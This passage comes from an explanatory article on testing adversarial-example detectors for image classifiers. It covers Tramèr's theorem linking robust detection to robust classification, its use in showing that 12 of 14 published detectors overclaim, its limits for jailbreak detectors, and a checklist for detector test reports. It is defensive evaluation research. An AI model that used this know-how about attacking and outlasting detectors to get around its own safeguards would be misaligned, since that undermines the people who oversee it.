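Both papers argue that a defence's success rate should fall to zero once the attacker can make large enough changes. With no limit, the attacker could replace a picture of a cat with a picture of a dog. If the rate levels off above zero, the attack probably isn't finding the best changes, so the test overstates how well the defence works. Crecchi and colleagues, three of whom had worked on Deep Neural Rejection, found that searches against it often got stuck among images it rejected, so the original results may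 have been somewhat optimistic. Both sets of tests also used small networks and tiny images, so they provide little evidence about large models.

### A robust detector implies a robust classifier

Tramèr (2021) proved in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* that, if computing time is ignored, detecting an altered image is easier than classifying it correctly despite the change by at most a factor of two in the size of the change.

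Here the detector and base model count as one system, which either classifies an image or rejects it. The system is robust on an image x at distance ε if it classifies x correctly and either rejects or correctly classifies every altered image within distance ε of x. According to the theorem, anyone with such a system can build a classifier that has no reject option and is robust at distance ε/2 on the same images.

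The new classifier works as follows:

1. Run the original system on the image. If it names a class, output that class.
2. If it rejects the image, search all images within distance ε/2 for one that it accepts, and output the class of that image.
3. If there is no such image, guess.

Suppose an attacker moves an image x by at most ε/2. If the system accepts the altered image, its answer is right, because that image is within ε of x. If the system rejects it, the search will find an accepted image, because x itself is close enough. Any image the search finds is at most ε/2 from the altered one, so by the triangle inequality it is within ε of x, and the system's answer for it is also right.

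Tramèr compares this to error-correcting codes. Suppose a sender transmits 000 for "no" and 111 for "yes". The receiver can detect up to two flipped digits, because it takes three flips to turn one codeword into the other. But the receiver can correct only one flip, by choosing the nearer codeword. If one flip turns 000 into 001, the receiver correctly reads it as 000, but if two flips turn 000 into 011, the receiver wrongly reads it as 111.

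Conversely, one can turn a classifier that is robust at distance ε/2 into a detector that is robust at distance ε by rejecting any image that has a differently classified neighbour within ε/2. This detector also rejects normal images that the classifier labels correctly but not robustly.

Neither construction is practical, because searching every image within some distance takes far too long. The theorem is still useful for checking claims about detectors. Suppose a CIFAR-10 detector is said to protect 90% of images when an attacker can change each pixel by up to 8/255 of its range. The theorem then implies that a slow classifier exists that is 90% accurate against changes of up to 4/255. The best known classifier reached only about 79%, so the detector claim deserves as much scepticism as a claim to have built a classifier that reaches 90%.

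Tramèr applied this check to 14 published detectors, and 12 of them implied classifiers far better than any then known. A CIFAR-10 detector from 2019 implied 75% accuracy at a size of change where the best classifier had 30%. Another misclassified 5% of normal images, wrongly flagged up to 20% of them and missed up to 19% of attacked ones. Even if those errors never overlapped, it would protect at least 100 − 5 − 20 − 19 = 56% of images, compared with 10% for the best classifier at half the distance. Its developers had tested it against attackers who knew about it, so Tramèr suspects that their attacks were too weak. In their MNIST test, the attacker could make changes larger than the average distance from one digit to the nearest image of a different digit, which is enough to reduce any detector to chance.

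The theorem doesn't prove that these claims are false. A detector's developers might have made a breakthrough in robust classification without noticing, or unlimited computing time might make robust classification much easier. Tramèr doubts the second possibility, because the main limit seems to be a lack of data. Robust training reaches 100% accuracy on attacked training images from CIFAR-10, so more computation wouldn't obviously improve accuracy on new images. Results for defences with mathematical guarantees match the theorem closely. One certified detector protected 37% of CIFAR-10 images against changes of 8/255, and a certified classifier protected 39% against changes half as large (4/255).

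Gluch, Goldwasser and Struss (2025), in *Does More Compute Make Every Adversarial Attack Transferable?*, studied defenders who can flag inputs as well as answer them. For tasks with many valid answers, such as generating text, they constructed an example in which a defender who does more computation after seeing the input is provably stronger than any fixed model. The example is artificial and relies on cryptographic assumptions, so it doesn't show that the 12 image detectors work as claimed. But it weakens the assumption that slow defences are never better, at least for generative models.

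Tramèr's theorem has two other important limits. It requires a distance measure that satisfies the triangle inequality. Stickers and patches are usually measured by the number of adjoining pixels changed, which doesn't satisfy it. The theorem also covers only attackers whose changes are limited to a certain size. Jailbreaks aren't restricted in this way, so the theorem can't be used directly to check claims about jailbreak detectors.

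### What a test report should contain

Many papers don't specify which attackers they are defending against. *Adversarial Defense in Cybersecurity* (2025) reviewed research that uses generative adversarial networks (pairs of networks trained to compete) and found that 179 of 200 detection papers named no specific main threat. A high score in such a paper is hard to interpret because it is unclear what would count as a failure.

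Drawing mainly on Carlini and colleagues' recommendations, a report on an activation-based detector should include:

- **The attacker.** State the attacker's goal, the changes allowed, and what the attacker knows about the base model and the detector. If any part is secret, explain how the defender would replace it after a leak.
- **Performance without an attack.** Give the base model's accuracy, the false positive rate and the full ROC curve. Include harmless noisy inputs if the system will receive them.
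- **All four outcomes under attack.** Report how many inputs the base model got right or wrong, and how many of each the detector flagged. Lu and colleagues did this, which makes it possible to see that many of their attacks hadn't fooled the base model.
- **One combined error rate.** Count an image as protected only if the system accepts and correctly classifies the original, and rejects or correctly classifies every altered version tried. Tramèr asks for this figure because an AUROC alone can't be compared with the results of robust classifiers.
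- **Several different attacks.** Show informed and uninformed attackers separately, and include attacks that the detector didn't train on. The fast gradient sign method is too weak to be the only test, and two nearly identical attacks add little.
- **Success at every size of change.** Extend the curve until the defence fails completely.
- **Signs that the attacks worked properly.** Attackers with more knowledge or more freedom should succeed at least as often as those with less, and random noise should do worse than a deliberate attack. If not, the test is probably faulty.
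- **Code and trained models.** Other researchers need both the base model and the detector to repeat the test.

The combined error rate should be calculated from the worst result for each image, not the average over attacks. Suppose one attack succeeds on 30% of images and another succeeds on a different 30%. The average success rate is 30%, but an attacker who can try both will succeed on 60% of images.

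Carlini and colleagues warn that a useless defence could satisfy every item on their checklist, and that some of the strongest defences don't satisfy them all. A detector's developers also have to try seriously to defeat it, after spending months trying to make it work.
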